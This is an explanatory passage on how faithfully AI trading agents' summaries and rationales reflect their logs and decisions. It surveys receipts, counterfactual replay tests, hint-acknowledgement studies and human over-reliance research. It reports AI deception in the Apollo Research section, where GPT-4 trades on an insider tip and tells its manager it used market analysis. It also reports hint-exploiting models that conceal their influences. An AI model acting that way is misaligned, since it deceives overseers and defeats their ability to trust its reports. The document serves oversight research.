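#### Valid links to the wrong item

Suppose the agent sold 300 shares on Monday and another 300 on Tuesday, and Tuesday's summary links to Monday's fill. The fill is real and the log is intact, but Monday's fill isn't evidence of Tuesday's sale. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) designed a "receipt" to catch such mistakes. It ties together the exact words of the claim, the passage that supports it, the steps the agent took up to that point, and the version of the source.

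The researchers then tested the design with 1,280 deliberate swaps, such as attaching evidence from one run to a claim from another, and the receipts exposed 1,275 of them. When they moved only the claims, an ordinary citation plus a separate log caught 18% of the swaps, adding a shared run number raised that to 23%, and the full receipt caught 99%. Creating and checking a receipt takes about two milliseconds, so speed is no reason for a trading system to leave it out.

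A correct link doesn't prove that the evidence supports the claim, and Hu and colleagues test for that support separately. Their simplest check accepts a claim if at least half of its words appear in the linked passage. It would accept "sold 300 shares at $103" for a passage that says "sold 300 shares at $96.90", because four of the claim's five words match. In the experiment, it accepted all 16 claims that the researchers had written to fool it.

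A stricter check also compares numbers and names and looks for contradictions. On 384 pairs of claims and passages that people judged independently, it wrongly accepted 7% of the unsupported claims, compared with 32% for the word count. On kinds of error that were new to it, it accepted 9% of unsupported claims and rejected 16% of supported ones. In a trading summary, code can compare prices and quantities exactly, so only claims in words need this kind of check. The supervisor should see a rejected claim as "unconfirmed" rather than "false".

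The design assumes an honest and complete log, so a receipt, like a hash chain, can't expose an order that the software never recorded.

#### Which links are facts and which are guesses

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents the links as a diagram. A reviewer starts from a claim in the agent's final report and follows lines back to the files, commands and tests behind it. Code extracts the log entries, but a language model decides how to group them and which claims they support. *LEDGER* therefore describes the diagram as an aid to auditing, not a source of truth, and keeps the original entries one click away.

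They demonstrate it on two sessions with a coding agent. In one, the agent added a function to a software library and its first tests passed. The agent then checked how similar functions handle missing data, changed the code and added another test. The final report mentioned one successful test run, while the diagram showed which test covered which part of the work. The paper doesn't measure how often the inferred links are right or whether reviewers find errors faster, so it supports the idea of such a diagram more than this particular version.

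A trading summary can follow the same principle with solid and dotted lines. Order 431-1 and its fill have the same broker number, so a solid line connects them. The line from the headline to the purchase is dotted because only the agent's rationale links the two.

### How well such summaries match the log

In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) tested whether summaries improve when code checks the facts before a model writes the prose. Their system splits the user's goal into small requirements. At each step in the log, a language model proposes which requirements the agent treated as settled and points to the evidence for each. Code discards any pointer that leads nowhere or to the wrong kind of entry. It then compares the agent's behaviour with the remaining evidence and labels any mismatch. Finally, the model turns this structured report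 into a narrative, with instructions to mention only what the report contains.

In a trading log, one requirement might be to confirm that the $103 order is no longer open. If the agent sells the shares without that confirmation, the label is "ungrounded". If the broker has sent confirmation but the agent keeps asking for it, the label is "missed external evidence". Either label could alert a supervisor to a fault that a fluent account of a successful sale would leave out.

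The researchers ran the system on 548 logs from agents that answered questions with tools such as web search. A person wrote a reference report for 32 of the logs. The system's reports matched 82% of the reference entries on average, compared with 6% for reports that the same language model wrote in a single attempt. One wrong detail made a whole entry count as an error, so the 6% doesn't mean that nearly everything in those reports was false.

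The narratives are closer to what a supervisor would read. Human evaluators were satisfied overall with 97% of the system's narratives but only 31% of those the model wrote straight from the log. A reasonably complete narrative could still be wrong about what happened, since evaluators found 73% of the direct narratives reasonably complete but 46% clearly unfaithful to the log.

A language model was a poor substitute for the human evaluators when it gave overall ratings. Of the 23 direct narratives that both rated, the model rated 83% favourably and the people rated 22% favourably. The model did much better when it compared narratives with the checked report, flagging 14 of the 16 that people had found unfaithful. An automatic reviewer should therefore compare a summary with verified facts instead of giving a general opinion of it.

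The human ratings cover only 12 questions, and none of the logs came from trading. The quality of the log also mattered, as the system's reports matched 90% of the reference for one agent with detailed tool records but only 64% for an agent whose logs had no explicit tool calls. Vineis and colleagues acknowledge that their system can explain only what the log contains.

### A summary can match the log and still mislead

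All three papers compare an agent's claims with stored data, and none examines the model's computation. Suppose the agent in record 412 would have bought the shares without any headline. The statement "the agent's stated reason was that the headline pointed to higher earnings" would still match the record, and its link would pass every check. The supervisor could conclude from it that the agent trades on news.

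Vineis and colleagues call a narrative faithful if it matches the log, which is a weaker standard than matching how the decision was made. The two standards are equivalent for the $97 exit because a fixed rule made the sale. But a narrative can match a language model's log without matching how the model decided, and only experiments that change the inputs can show how much the narrative differs from the actual decision process. The wording of the summary should reflect this limit.

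| What made the decision | Wording the record can support |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule | "Sold because the price was $96.98 and the rule sells at $97 or below" |
| Numerical model | "Bought because the score was 0.82 and the threshold is 0.60" |
| Language model | "Bought; the agent's stated reason was…" |

### Layouts for a day and an incident

A daily summary has to leave out most of the day's 40 or so decisions. If a model chooses which to mention, it may describe three profitable trades and omit the largest loss. Code should select them by a fixed rule, such as including the largest gain, the largest loss and every exception.

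| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Needs attention | Code blocked a $45,000 purchase; one approval expired |
| Decisions | 40 in total: 25 holds, 13 filled orders, 1 blocked order, 1 expired approval |
| Closed trades | Loss of $870: $932 lost on the 300 shares, $62 gained on other sales |
| Largest loss | The 300 shares, with a link to the summary of that trade |
| Changes to the model, rules or limits | None |
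| Gaps | No reasoning summary from the provider for nine decisions; two unsupported claims removed |

The exceptions come first because a supervisor in a hurry may read only the top line. Code should also check that the counts add up to the number of records, since a missing decision would otherwise go unnoticed.

An incident report needs a different layout, because people write the first version before they know the cause. *Omni-Decision* (2026), a design for agents that work with video and other media, keeps confirmed evidence, open questions and unresolved conflicts in separate fields. The same division suits an incident report, and the table applies it to the earlier case of an agent that resends its order after a server error and ends up with 600 shares.

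| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Effect | The account holds 600 shares worth about $60,000 instead of 300 |
| Confirmed | The broker filled both orders; the agent's log contains a server error after the first |
| In conflict | The agent's record lists 300 shares, the broker's report 600 |
| Suspected cause | The software gave the second attempt a new identifier |
| Unknown | Whether the same fault duplicated any earlier orders |
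| Next step | Keep the agent halted; compare a month of orders with the broker's list; name the person responsible |

A suspected cause moves to the confirmed row only when someone links to the evidence, which in this case would be the two order messages with their different identifiers. The software should keep earlier versions of the page so that a later reader can see what the supervisor knew when deciding whether to sell the extra shares.

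## Testing whether an explanation matches what the model computed

To find out whether the headline mattered in record 412, the supervisor has to change something and see what the agent does. Researchers developed most of these experiments on exam questions, but some work just as well on a trading agent if its software has stored its inputs.

### What makes an explanation faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction. They argue that people can't measure faithfulness by rating explanations. A reader who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation, so the ratings measure plausibility. For example, experienced traders could agree that "headline points to higher earnings" is a good reason to buy without knowing whether the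 agent bought for that reason.

An explanation can improve users' decisions without matching what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a model's answers by highlighting words in the text. It highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and they would make better decisions, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works. Similarly, a trading agent might write more convincing reasons for its better trades even if none of them are the real reasons.

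They also reject classifying explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. An explanation short enough to read must leave out some of the computation, so a critic can always find a case where it fails. It is more useful to measure how faithful explanations are for a particular model, task or type of input. A supervisor could keep separate figures for purchases after news, purchases without news and changes to exit prices, since an agent might explain some of these more faithfully than others.

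### Four kinds of test

The table applies the main tests to record 412, the purchase of 300 shares at $100 after a headline and a price rise.

| Test | Example | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change an input | Replay the decision without the headline | Whether the action depended on the headline | How the model used the headline |
| Plant a cue | Add a note that the supervisor likes this share | Whether the explanation admits one known influence | Whether it admits influences that nobody planted |
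| Alter the reasoning | Replace "may be old news" with "published a minute ago" | Whether that step affected the action | Whether the text includes everything that affected the action |
| Inspect internal activity | Trace the network's calculations from the headline to the word "buy" | How the model computed the part that researchers can trace | The rest of the computation |

The most practical test for a supervisor is to change an input and rerun the model, because this needs only the stored record and access to the same model. If the explanation names a news headline as the main reason, removing the headline should usually change the action, while removing something the explanation treats as unimportant should not. The supervisor can also check whether the explanation changed with the action, as it does if the agent now holds and writes "no clear news".

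Removing one input at a time can mislead when either of two inputs would be enough to trigger a trade. Suppose the agent buys on a favourable headline or on a 2% price rise, and both are present. Removing either one alone doesn't stop the purchase, so a supervisor who tests them separately might conclude that neither mattered. The supervisor has to remove both at once to see that the purchase depends on having at least one of them.

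A headline can also contain more than one piece of information. Feng (2026), in *Track or Follow?*, found that 72% of news items about earnings appeared after the company's own filing, and that articles by outside contributors often reported the price move itself. If the headline is "Shares jump on hopes of higher earnings", deleting it removes both the news and a mention of the price rise. A better test would replace it with a headline that keeps the price move and drops the claim about earnings. This also avoids giving the model an empty field, which it may rarely have encountered.

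A trading agent's decision can depend as much on a report's wording as on its content. In *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), agents acted every time on an invented report about a company, but stopped acting on it after the researchers reworded it without changing the event it described. An explanation that cited only the event would have been incomplete, and a test that only deleted the report would not have exposed the omission.

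Planting a cue gives the tester more control, since the tester knows exactly what was added. For example, a supervisor could take copies of old decisions, add a list of the day's biggest gainers like the one given to the agents that Barton and colleagues studied, and count how many of the affected rationales mention the list. Such tests should run in a replay with no connection to the broker, because a planted cue in a live account could cause a real trade.

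Researchers can alter the reasoning a model writes before its answer to test whether that reasoning affects the answer. *RFEval* (2026) inserts an argument for a different conclusion and checks whether the model follows it or points out a flaw in it. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one step of an agent's reasoning with a contradictory one, then has the agent redo everything after that step. Both methods need the full reasoning trace, which the largest providers withhold, so they suit models that a firm runs on its own computers.

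A model's internal activity is the most direct evidence, but most supervisors cannot examine it. Doing so requires access to the model's weights and specialists who can interpret them, and even they can trace only part of what happens in a large model.

### A worked test on 100 stored decisions

Suppose the supervisor selects 100 purchases that followed a favourable headline. The software replays each one with a neutral headline, keeping the original prices and account data, and the action changes in 62 of them. The original rationale cited the headline in 40 of those 62.

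disclosure rate = 40 ÷ 62 = 65%

In the other 22 decisions, the headline appears to have affected the action, but the supervisor couldn't have learned this from the rationale. With only 62 cases, the margin of error is wide, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 52% to 75%.

#### The decisions that didn't change

The disclosure rate excludes the 38 purchases that the agent made even without the headline. Suppose the rationale had cited the headline in 25 of those.

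| Result of the replay | Cited the headline | Didn't cite it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action changed | 40 | 22 | 62 |
| Action stayed the same | 25 | 13 | 38 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The headline mattered in 40 of the 65 cases where the rationale cites it, or 62%, and in 62 of all 100 decisions, also 62%. The agent apparently cites headlines regardless of whether they affect its decision, so a supervisor can't use a citation to judge whether a particular purchase depended on one. If the rationale had cited the headline in only 5 of the 38 unchanged purchases, the headline would have mattered in 40 of the 45 cases where it was cited, or 89%, and citations would be well worth reading. The disclosure rate is 65% in both cases.

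*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) discusses models of human choices, but it suggests another comparison that can be used for trading agents. A separate model receives the inputs and the finished order, and writes a reason for it. If this model cites the headline in 40 of the same 62 decisions, the agent's own rationale is no better a guide to how it decided than a guess by a model that had no part in the trade.

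#### Actions that change anyway

A model can respond differently to the same input, so some of the 62 changes might have happened with the original headline in place. To estimate how many, the supervisor replays all 100 decisions without altering the inputs. If 12 actions change in this replay, about 50 of the 62 changes are due to the missing headline.

The corrected disclosure rate depends on which 12 decisions drop out, and one replay can't identify them. If the rationale cited the headline in all 12, the rate falls to 28 ÷ 50, or 56%. If it cited the headline in none of them, the rate rises to 40 ÷ 50, or 80%. An honest report would give this range as well as the original 65%.

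In *TriEx*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of safeguard when studying poker-playing agents. They compared the original decision with two reruns, one with nothing changed and one with a single input changed, and ran each condition 50 times.

Ten runs with the headline and ten without would be enough for a useful test of a trading agent. If the agent buys in nine runs with the headline and in one without it, the headline clearly matters. If the counts are six and four, chance could easily explain the difference. A reasonable rule is to count a decision as dependent on the headline only if the gap is six runs or more. Even an agent that tossed a coin in every run would produce such a gap in only about one decision in 85. The supervisor then calculates the disclosure rate for the decisions that count as dependent.

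This takes 2,000 model calls for 100 decisions. That's too many to repeat every night but reasonable before a new model or prompt goes live, since either can change the result.

#### Deciding what counts as a citation

"Positive news flow" might count as a reference to the headline, while "favourable conditions" might not. The supervisor should write down a rule for what counts as a reference before seeing the replay results, and ideally two people should label the rationales separately. Otherwise, someone who knows the results can easily interpret the agent's vague statements too generously.

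The summaries that the supervisor reads can include the final result, such as "In tests, 62% of purchases like this one changed when the headline was removed, compared with 12% when nothing was changed." Someone has checked this claim about the agent's behaviour, and it is a better basis for setting approval limits than the agent's description of itself.

### How often models admit what influenced them

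*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin, Michael and colleagues, made the planted-cue test well known. In one version, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 a few example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern. Across the paper's tests, such cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. Both models are now obsolete, but researchers still use the same test design.

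Anthropic tested the explanations of reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers asked each question with and without a hint. In the cases where the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the reasoning trace mentioned it. The hint appeared in 25% of these traces for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length wasn't a sign that an explanation was complete.

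The study also tested models whose training rewarded answers they could get by exploiting a hint. The models learned to use the hint but mentioned it less than 2% of the time. The training did not reward them for accurately explaining how they reached an answer. An agent trained on trading returns could likewise learn to exploit a pattern without ever mentioning it.

#### A larger test in 2026

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the hint test on 12 models with public weights. It used 498 questions from two collections of multiple-choice exam questions and six types of hint, including a suggestion from the user and pressure to agree with an earlier answer. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and the models acknowledged the hint in about 70% of these.

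Acknowledgment rates varied widely between models. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9%. Rates also varied by type of hint. Models acknowledged a suggestion from the user in 53.9% of cases, but pressure to stay consistent in only 35.5%. A trading agent often faces both kinds of influence, because it reads the supervisor's opinions and its own earlier decisions.

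Using a simple keyword search, Young also found an acknowledgement of the influence in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Young interprets this as models recognising the influence and suppressing it. Answers are also much shorter than traces, which could explain some of the gap without any suppression. Either way, a supervisor who receives only a rationale or a summary may miss the influence, because the largest providers hide the traces, where an acknowledgement is most likely to appear.

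These rates depend on how the researcher measures them. In related research on the same 10,276 cases, Young found that three ways of classifying the text gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The main study is also limited because its 41,832 runs include only one run without a hint and one with each hint for every model and question. Young used settings meant to make the answers repeatable, but without repeated runs the study can't show how many answers would have changed even with no hint.

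Comparing Young's figures with Anthropic's results would therefore be a poor way to measure progress between 2025 and 2026. Young's figures also don't apply directly to Robinhood's in-app agents, which run on OpenAI and Anthropic models that customers can't download. But they do show that a supervisor shouldn't assume one model's disclosure rate holds for another.

Whether a model acknowledges an influence may also depend on how that influence affects its answer. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If trading agents behave similarly, they would be more likely to mention in their rationales a suspicious headline they ignored than a useful cue they followed.

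#### Whether the written reasoning affects the answer

A model can mention the right factors in reasoning that has no effect on its answer. Lanham and colleagues tested this on Claude models in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short, adding mistakes to it and rewording it. According to Young, they found that the reasoning's effect on the answer varied considerably from task to task.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested individual reasoning steps in 16 models. A step counts as necessary if removing it changes the answer. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. In OpenAI's o4-mini, whose reasoning was trained with reinforcement learning, 74% to 88% were necessary on five of the six tasks, but 24% were on the sixth, a set of medical questions.

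One task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, which resembles an agent's judgement of a headline. The low figures for general-purpose models suggest that much of the text they write before such a judgement makes no difference to it. However, this test can underestimate the value of repeated reasoning. If two steps state that the news is good, removing either one changes nothing, even if the model relied on that point.

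#### Mental arithmetic inside a model

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They found two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the sum, the other worked out its last digit exactly, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

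The answer was correct and the explanation described a valid method, so checking either one would not have revealed a problem. The model had probably learned from human descriptions how to explain addition, but had learned to perform it in a way that no textbook describes. A trading rationale could arise the same way, since the training data includes a lot of writing about why people buy shares.

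This is strong evidence that a model's stated method can differ from the one it uses, but it comes from one small calculation. Nobody has traced a complete trading decision in this way, with its news, prices, account data and instructions, so the arithmetic example can't show how large the difference usually is.

### What the finance studies measure

Several finance papers evaluate the reasoning of trading agents, but most of them measure something other than faithfulness as Jacovi and Goldberg define it.

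Deng, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaQuanter*, trained an agent to trade shares in five large American companies and call tools for the data it needed. Three raters with PhDs scored its output for 50 inputs on a scale from 0 to 2. The agent averaged 1.70 for calling the tools it had said it needed, 1.28 for supporting its claims with the results, and 1.68 for avoiding redundant calls. An untrained agent of the same type scored 1.38, 1.18 and 1.32.

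In what the paper calls a faithfulness analysis, raters compared the text with the tool records, as in the claim checks of the previous section, so they couldn't tell whether the data influenced the trade. The training penalised using too many tools, so the large improvement in avoiding redundant calls is unsurprising. Support for the agent's claims, which matters more to a supervisor, improved by only 0.10.

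*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) had 21 language models manage simulated portfolios using live prices for 50 trading days. A separate model labelled each day's reasoning by whether it referred to news, past prices or the current position, and news came up most often. Because the labels only record what the reasoning mentions, an agent that wrote about the news but traded on price movements would get the same label as one that traded on the news.

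The same study tested whether the agents' decisions were better than random by replacing each day's portfolio with one from several days earlier. On prediction markets, where people bet on events, old portfolios did noticeably worse. For shares, a two-day delay made almost no difference to returns. These results give some evidence of how quickly a decision loses its value, but not of which information the agent used to make it.

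#### Investment advice that depends mostly on one answer

In *One Size Fits None* (2026), Ross and Lo examined the inputs directly. They generated 1,000 imaginary clients whose age, income, savings, investment horizon and attitude to risk varied almost independently. Four OpenAI models recommended a portfolio for each client, and the researchers fitted simpler statistical models that predicted the recommendations from the clients' details.

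In most of the models, the client's stated tolerance for risk carried 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, and income hardly mattered. The concentration score is the sum of the squares of each input's share of the weight. An input with 88% of the weight contributes 0.88² = 0.77 on its own, close to the total score of 0.78 for GPT-4o's advice on shares. Five equally important inputs would score 5 × 0.2² = 0.20. GPT-5.4, the strongest model tested, spread the weight more evenly.

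These results show how an explanation can mislead without containing a false sentence. Suppose a model recommends a portfolio "in view of your age, income, time horizon and tolerance for risk". All four facts were in the prompt, but changing the client's income might leave the recommendation almost the same. Ross and Lo compared the models' rationales on qualities such as depth and relevance to the client, but didn't count how many accurately conveyed which inputs mattered.

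A supervisor could use their method in such a count by fitting a simple model to a few hundred of an agent's past decisions, ranking the inputs by weight, and comparing the ranking with how often each input appears in the rationales. This works only if the simple model predicts the decisions well and the inputs vary separately. In real markets, good news and rising prices often come together, so the supervisor would need to generate some artificial cases in which they don't.

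#### Better reasoning without better returns

In *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (Huang, Alrassan and colleagues, 2026), several agents proposed, criticised and revised portfolios. Another language model scored their reasoning for logic, evidence, attention to alternatives and sound causal claims. More detailed prompts raised the average score from about 0.72 to 0.84. But across 210 runs, the score barely correlated with total return (0.03) or return relative to risk (0.07).

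The prompts asked for many of the qualities that the scoring rewarded, which helps to explain the higher scores. The study measures whether an argument is well constructed, but such an argument may not have influenced the decision. The weak link with returns doesn't prove that the reasoning was unfaithful, because an agent can accurately report a strategy that makes no money.

When a system uses several agents, code can at least calculate how the software combined their proposals. *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (Pei, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives each of three agents a share of the credit based on the past results of all seven possible combinations of agents, and logs how these shares affect the final portfolio. This explains exactly how the proposals were combined, but not why each language model proposed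 what it did.

#### Poker as a test of complicated decisions

*TriEx*, the poker study, comes closer to testing explanations against decisions. Poker is a useful substitute for trading because the player has incomplete information and software can calculate the odds. Before each move, the agent had to write down its reasoning, its planned action and its assessment of the other players. Wang and colleagues then used fixed rules and other language models to check the explanation against the action and the calculated odds.

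Most explanations passed the checks before the shared cards appeared, but the checks classified many more as rationalised afterwards, when the decisions involved more information. This suggests that a trading agent's explanation of a simple purchase might be more reliable than its explanation of a complicated options trade.

However, the checks count an implausible justification as a sign of rationalisation, so an agent that honestly reported a foolish reason could fail. The language models that did part of the checking also became less reliable in the complicated positions, where explanations seemed to get worse, so some of the apparent decline may be due to checking errors.

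The study's experiment with the agents' beliefs avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of the text. The researchers changed one trait in an agent's stored profile of an opponent, such as how aggressively the opponent plays, and nothing else. The action changed in about 26% of cases, and the shifts were about 89% consistent with the expected direction. The stored profiles therefore influenced the play, even if the written explanations were sometimes poor.

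Wang and colleagues also cite Alpha Arena, a contest in which language models traded in live markets and often gave explanations that differed from their trades, but they give no rate. None of the trading studies here removes an input and compares the resulting trade with the stated reason, so a supervisor who runs the worked test would learn something these studies don't provide.

### The insider tip that the report left out

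In 2023, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, had GPT-4 manage a portfolio at an imaginary firm. *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*, by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, describes the experiment. The firm was doing badly, and messages urged the model to improve its results. The model also received a tip about an unannounced merger. Management had made clear that it disapproved of insider trading.

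The model traded on the tip. In its private reasoning, it wrote that the information came from an insider and that it should not reveal this, but its report to the manager attributed the purchase to ordinary market analysis. Nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone. The market, the firm and the money were simulated.

The report was more seriously unfaithful than a rationale that omits a hint in an exam question, because it left out the fact the manager needed to know. It was also so plausible that a manager who had only the report, or a summary based on it, would have had no reason to investigate.

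A decision record like record 412 stores every input, so it would contain the tip. A reviewer should therefore read the messages the agent received before the trade first, and its explanation afterwards. If the record contains a message about an unannounced merger and the rationale mentions only market trends, the reviewer can replay the decision without that message. If the agent then holds instead of buying, and does so over several runs, that would be good evidence that the tip caused the purchase.

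The researchers designed the situation to create pressure and temptation, so the experiment can't show how often agents behave this way in ordinary trading. GPT-4 is also several generations old. But the experiment shows that a language model can write one reason in its private reasoning and give its supervisor a different one, without anyone asking it to.

### When a reasoning trace is still good evidence

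METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, argued in 2025 that researchers had drawn too pessimistic a conclusion from the hint tests. Its reply, *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, points out that a model can use a simple hint, such as "the answer is C", without writing anything down. When METR made the hints so complicated that the models had to work through them in writing, the traces almost always showed that the models had used them.

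On this view, the value of a trace depends on how much the model needs it. A model that can't solve a problem without pages of working has to write at least some of that working in text a person could read. The text may still omit things, but at least part of it must contribute to the answer. The o4-mini results agree with this, since removing a step usually changed the answer on five of the six tasks.

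The argument is persuasive for long calculations, but many trading decisions are much simpler. The next table gives a rough judgement of how far the argument applies to a few decisions in the running account.

| Decision | Need for written reasoning | What the trace is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Buy or hold after a favourable headline | Probably little | Weak evidence of why the agent bought |
| Choose a size that loses at most $1,000 at the $97 exit | Some; the answer is 333 shares | Useful working, but code should do the sum anyway |
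| Compare ten option spreads by cost, worst loss and expiry | Probably a good deal | Better evidence, if the full trace is available |

The purchase in record 412 belongs in the first row. A model can read a headline, recognise it as good news and generate "buy" without writing any intermediate text, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku could add two numbers without writing out the steps. The model could therefore make the same trade even if its trace omitted the true reason.

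A supervisor can test this by switching reasoning off, if the provider allows it, and replaying the 100 stored decisions. Suppose 88 of the replayed actions match the originals, the same number as with reasoning on. The agent evidently doesn't need its reasoning to make these decisions, so the trace deserves little weight as an explanation. If only 50 match, the reasoning affects many of the decisions, but the supervisor would still need to alter individual steps to find out which ones matter.

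Difficult-looking work in the trace isn't enough to show that an explanation is faithful. The agents studied by Barton and colleagues, for instance, worked out how close they were to a forced closure but didn't change their position sizes.

A trace can contain a useful warning even if it explains the decision poorly. In Apollo's experiment, anyone who read the private reasoning would have learned about the insider tip and the plan to hide it. If a trace or a provider's summary mentions confidential information, a limit the agent intends to avoid, or something to keep from the supervisor, code can hold the order for approval. The absence of such a warning is much weaker evidence than its presence, because the models in Anthropic's training experiment exploited hints while almost never mentioning them. Code should therefore still check an order against every limit when its trace looks harmless.

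## What explanations do to a supervisor's judgment

A supervisor can read a perfectly faithful explanation and still approve a bad trade. Researchers test whether explanations help people catch mistakes by giving them advice that is sometimes wrong, with and without an explanation, and counting how often they follow it. In most of these experiments, the explanation made little difference or made people more likely to accept whatever the system advised.

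### Two kinds of mistake

A supervisor over-relies on an AI system by accepting a wrong decision and under-relies on it by rejecting a right one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also uses "over-reliance" for inappropriately handing a decision to an AI system. A customer who switches off approval because the agent's last ten reasons sounded sensible may be making this mistake.

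A decision is wrong here if it was a mistake given the information available at the time, such as a purchase based on a headline about a different company. Losing money does not by itself make a purchase wrong.

Suppose an agent proposes 100 trades, 80 sound and 20 bad. A sound trade earns $50 on average and a bad one loses $500.

| Supervisor | Sound trades approved | Bad trades rejected | Correct decisions | Result |
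|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | −$6,000 |
| Rejects some | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80% | −$1,500 |
| Rejects many | 60 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% | +$3,000 |

All three are right 80% of the time, but the first has an over-reliance rate of 100% and the third has an under-reliance rate of 25%. An experiment that reports only average accuracy would not show this difference.

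### Experiments with financial advice

The same thing happened in a small lending experiment. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues asked 121 people to decide on 12 loan applications, each with an AI recommendation. Four of the recommendations were wrong. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also saw how much weight the model gave to each input, and a third saw the predicted profit or loss from lending and from not lending.

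Accuracy was about 66% in every group. But people who saw predicted profits rejected only 29% of the wrong recommendations, while people who saw no explanation rejected 38%. Those who saw predicted profits also accepted slightly more of the right recommendations, so the two effects cancelled out. This was a pilot study and chance could explain the difference (p = 0.14), but the result is a reason to keep an agent's profit forecast off the approval card. The card can still show the possible loss at the $97 exit, which code calculates.

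A larger experiment, *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), measured how far advice changes people's investment choices. The 400 participants, all South Korean employees, first divided an imaginary pension among 11 products. Each then saw an aggressive or a cautious portfolio from an OpenAI model, with or without a short rationale, and could revise their original choice.

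About 37% of the difference between the two recommended portfolios appeared in people's final choices. The figure was 41% when the recommendation came with a rationale and 32% when it didn't, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.179). The data are consistent with anything from a slight decrease to an increase of about 22 percentage points, so the experiment doesn't rule out an influence. It also can't show whether rationales improve judgment, because neither portfolio was the right answer.

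People weren't good judges of their own portfolios either. About 27% believed their original choice offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the recommendation, and only 3% were correct. A supervisor this overconfident could reject sound proposals as easily as bad ones.

An adviser's style can also influence trust more than the quality of its advice does. In the laboratory study *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), people trusted an extroverted AI adviser more than a conscientious one, although the extroverted adviser gave worse advice.

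### What an explanation adds to a recommendation

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports one of the largest tests, with 1,626 participants who either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, so that each could correct the other's mistakes.

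On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. When the words behind the answer were also highlighted, accuracy was 88%, and explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks. Explanations tended to make people accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

A confidence score was therefore as useful as an explanation, but the researchers first had to adjust the scores to match how often the model was right. A trading model's "85% confident" score has not been checked in this way. The supervisor could instead replay the decision ten times and show how many replays led to the same order, though the model can make the same mistake every time.

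*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then a replacement for it. A simulated AI named the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. In the ordinary version, its suggestion and explanation appeared at once. In three other versions, people had to either answer first, wait 30 seconds or click before they saw the suggestion.

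| Correct choice of ingredient | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Answer first, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people did far better without it. The delays recovered some of that loss, but overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people also followed good suggestions a little less often. Based on the table, their accuracy on meals where the AI was right must have fallen from roughly 72% to 67%. Accepting that drop to catch more of the AI's errors is worthwhile if a bad trade costs much more than a missed one.

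The three delays didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting. Every version with AI also included an explanation, so it's unclear how much of the drop from 49% to 8% came from the explanation rather than the suggestion. People gave the lowest ratings to the versions that protected them best, so a retail customer might well switch such a feature off.

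### Reasoning that people like and reasoning they can check

Newer experiments use the step-by-step text that language models write. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, with one error planted in some of it. People preferred formats that began with a plan or split the problem into parts, but they detected and located errors better in a plain sequence of steps. With the preferred formats, they also raised more false alarms, and they had high trust in the reasoning and little willingness to check it.

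*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people who agreed with a model's reasoning and trusted it more detected fewer of its errors. Participants weren't assigned to trust the model, so this doesn't prove that trust caused the misses. People were particularly poor at noticing omitted steps. This is a serious weakness in a supervisor, because a rationale that leaves out bad news can read as well as a complete one.

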